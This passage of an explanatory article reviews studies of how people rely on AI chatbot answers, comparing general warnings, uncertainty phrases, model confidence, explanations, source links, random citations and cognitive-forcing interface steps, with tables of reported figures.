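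Participants saw the warning only four times. Bo and colleagues expect such warnings to work best on new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears all the time.

### A warning and a signal compared

In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts every answer. A general warning then makes her reject one answer in ten, whether it is right or wrong. Alternatively, a signal flags 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones, and she rejects the flagged answers.

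| | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| General warning | 72 | 18 | 10% | 90% | 74 |
| Signal | 76 | 10 | 5% | 50% | 86 |

With the warning, she accepts 8 fewer right answers and 2 fewer wrong ones. The warning therefore helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. With the signal, she accepts 4 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones, so it helps even when errors do little harm.

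A signal can also mislead her. Of the 86 answers without a flag, 10 (about 12%) are wrong. If she used to catch some errors herself but now treats a missing flag as a guarantee that an answer is correct, she may miss more of them.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A model can give such a signal in words, and people do respond to the words. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives these figures, among others:

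| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that each phrase received about 25 ratings, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of real differences. The gap between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large to be due to chance.

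In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt change people's answers when they can also open links and search the web. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. In two groups, some of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt instead of a plain yes or no.

| Expression of doubt | Right answers accepted: plain, then doubtful | Wrong answers accepted: plain, then doubtful |
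| --- | --- | --- |
| First person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 92%, 89% | 56%, 48% |
| Impersonal ("It's not clear, but...") | 95%, 83% | 67%, 52% |

The impersonal wording lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The first-person wording lowered it by 3 points for right answers and 8 for wrong ones, though this breakdown was exploratory. In the main analysis, people whose AI expressed doubt in the first person got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. People without any AI got 74%, mostly by searching the web, so in this experiment expressing doubt did little more than offset the accuracy people lost by using an AI that was wrong half the time.

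The AI's expressions of doubt did not match its errors well, so they were poor evidence that an answer was wrong. They seem to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Biswas and Lin found weak evidence of the same behaviour in real chat logs, where uncertainty was the only feature of answers reliably associated more with checking the answer than with challenging it.

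A user who can't check, or doesn't, gains from an expression of doubt only if the model expresses it more often when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, she should reject a doubtful answer only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, that requires

share of wrong answers with doubt / share of right answers with doubt > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a user should reject an answer because the AI expresses doubt only if it doubts its wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate it doubts its right ones. At 95% accuracy, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. The more accurate the AI, the more closely its doubts must track its errors to justify rejecting an answer. A weaker link is enough to justify a quick check.

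Companies also have a commercial reason to leave expressions of doubt out of an AI's answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less willing to use the AI whose answers included "I'm not sure" than the one whose answers never did (2.91 versus 3.25 out of 5).

### What the model knows and what readers infer

A model's internal confidence is often a better guide to when it might be wrong than its readers' judgment. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. For multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For short trivia answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and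 estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

To compare the two, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
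| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had useful information about their own errors, but their usual explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers of the multiple-choice explanations also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63% right, so a reader who expected ordinary performance would have guessed too high. The models are also old, and the gap may differ for current ones.

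In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models' responses begin with "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty, and also when the explanation was longer. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the stated level of certainty. Readers of the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54, against 0.57 for the shortest responses). A company that makes its chatbot more thorough could therefore raise trust in its wrong answers without adding any false statements.

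The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to estimate what honest wording would achieve. In those cases, readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants in these experiments overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful also needs a source to consult, a person to ask or the option of leaving the question blank.

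### Explanations and source links

Explanations have worked less well than their popularity suggests. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran the original experiment with Theta, the chatbot that Chen and colleagues later used. Theta answered four of eight questions wrong, as it did in the later study. The 308 participants saw its answers with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. The last column shows how people would have scored with an AI that is right 80% of the time, if they had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

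| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score in the experiment | Score with an 80% accurate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. With a more accurate AI, however, combining sources and explanations gives the best of the four scores, because accepting right answers matters more when there are more of them. All four scores in the last column are well below the 80% that people would get by accepting every answer. The researchers chose questions on which most people's hunches were wrong, so people may do better on familiar subjects.

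An explanation can also make people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave only a correct answer, 71% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it also gave an explanation.

Explanations reduce overreliance more when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations did so only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, a reader can follow a route drawn through a maze faster than she can find one, but she can't verify an explanation of how much water human skin contains without looking the figure up.

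Source links make looking things up easier, but 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked one, and people clicked links in only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had links and ignored them. People who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. Even so, they accepted the wrong answer most of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

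Answering also took longer when people opened sources, about 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1. If opening sources caused the whole difference in accuracy, and the AI was right 80% of the time, a person who opened them for 100 questions would spend an extra 103 minutes and get about 8 more right. That is roughly 13 minutes for each extra right answer, which is well worth it for a court filing but not for a trivia question.

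Asking the chatbot to check itself helped less. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people first used ChatGPT in their own way and then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. But people got past a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 11 cases across the study, and 7 of those involved checking sources.

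### Citations that support nothing

If people seldom open a link, its mere presence may persuade them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions each on any subject. A commercial chatbot answered, and the researchers' website added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, and others saw ones chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

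Ding and colleagues report that citations raised people's trust in answers, even when the citations were random. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some of them noticed the difference. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The website displayed each citation as a number, and users could see its web address by moving the mouse over it. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (just under 10%). Users who viewed the address of a random citation trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10, not a significant difference). Seeing the address thus seems to have removed the extra trust that a false citation added, though people who look may be more suspicious to begin with.

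The software added even the relevant citations after the chatbot had finished its answer, by searching Google for the answer and attaching the top results. Some real products may work similarly, and a page found this way can be about the right subject without supporting the claim. The study didn't record whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how many false ones people accepted. It does show that a company could raise trust by adding links that have no bearing on whether an answer is right.

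### Contradictions as a clue

An AI's answer sometimes contains evidence that it is wrong. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted the self-contradictory wrong answers 70% of the time and the consistent wrong answers 83% of the time.

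In this experiment, Theta's explanations contradicted themselves only when its answers were wrong. Noticing a contradiction was therefore more useful than in Chen and colleagues' later experiment, where self-contradictory answers were as likely to be right as wrong.

Contradictions are a limited clue. Nine of Theta's twelve wrong explanations were consistent, so a reader who caught only contradictions would have found at most a quarter of the errors. The comparison also rests on three questions, and people may have rejected those answers for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That might work better than highlighting improbable words, which Bo and colleagues tested, because a contradiction is a fault in the argument and an improbable word may not be a mistake.

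### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and doctors must sometimes consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions, in which people had to answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it.

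Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but people trusted and liked a system less when it made them perform better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The benefit went mainly to people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning they enjoy thinking hard. These people probably need the least help, so adding cognitive forcing may widen the gap between careful and careless users.

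Later tests have given mixed results. In one study that *AI Watchdog* describes, 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgments, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to follow a machine uncritically, and notes that doctors can stop responding to alerts when there are too many.

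The closest test with a chatbot comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment, in which one group saw reasoning without an answer. In the jar task, this group had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, their overreliance was 57%, compared with 85% for people given plain advice, but their underreliance was 33%, compared with 9%. The two rates add up to 90 points instead of 94, so most of the change came from people relying less on the advice whether it was right or wrong. Some probably skipped the calculation and kept their own estimate. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, the group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice.

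Everyone in that experiment answered alone before seeing any advice, which Bo and colleagues point out is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Most reliance experiments use this order, so someone who asks a chatbot a question without first trying to answer it may accept more wrong answers than these studies suggest.

Most of these tests were also too short to show what happens once a forced step becomes routine. Drivers with attention reminders learned to nudge the wheel and look away again. Chatbot users could similarly learn to click through a compulsory check, such as the one Liao and Sundar tested, without reading it.

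Requiring a check only when an answer shows some sign of trouble can limit both the effort and the habit. In the illustrative example, the signal flags 14 of 100 answers. If the user has to check those 14, and each check reveals the truth, she corrects 10 errors, keeps all 80 right answers and scores 90. Checking all 100 would raise her score to 100 but would take about seven times the effort.
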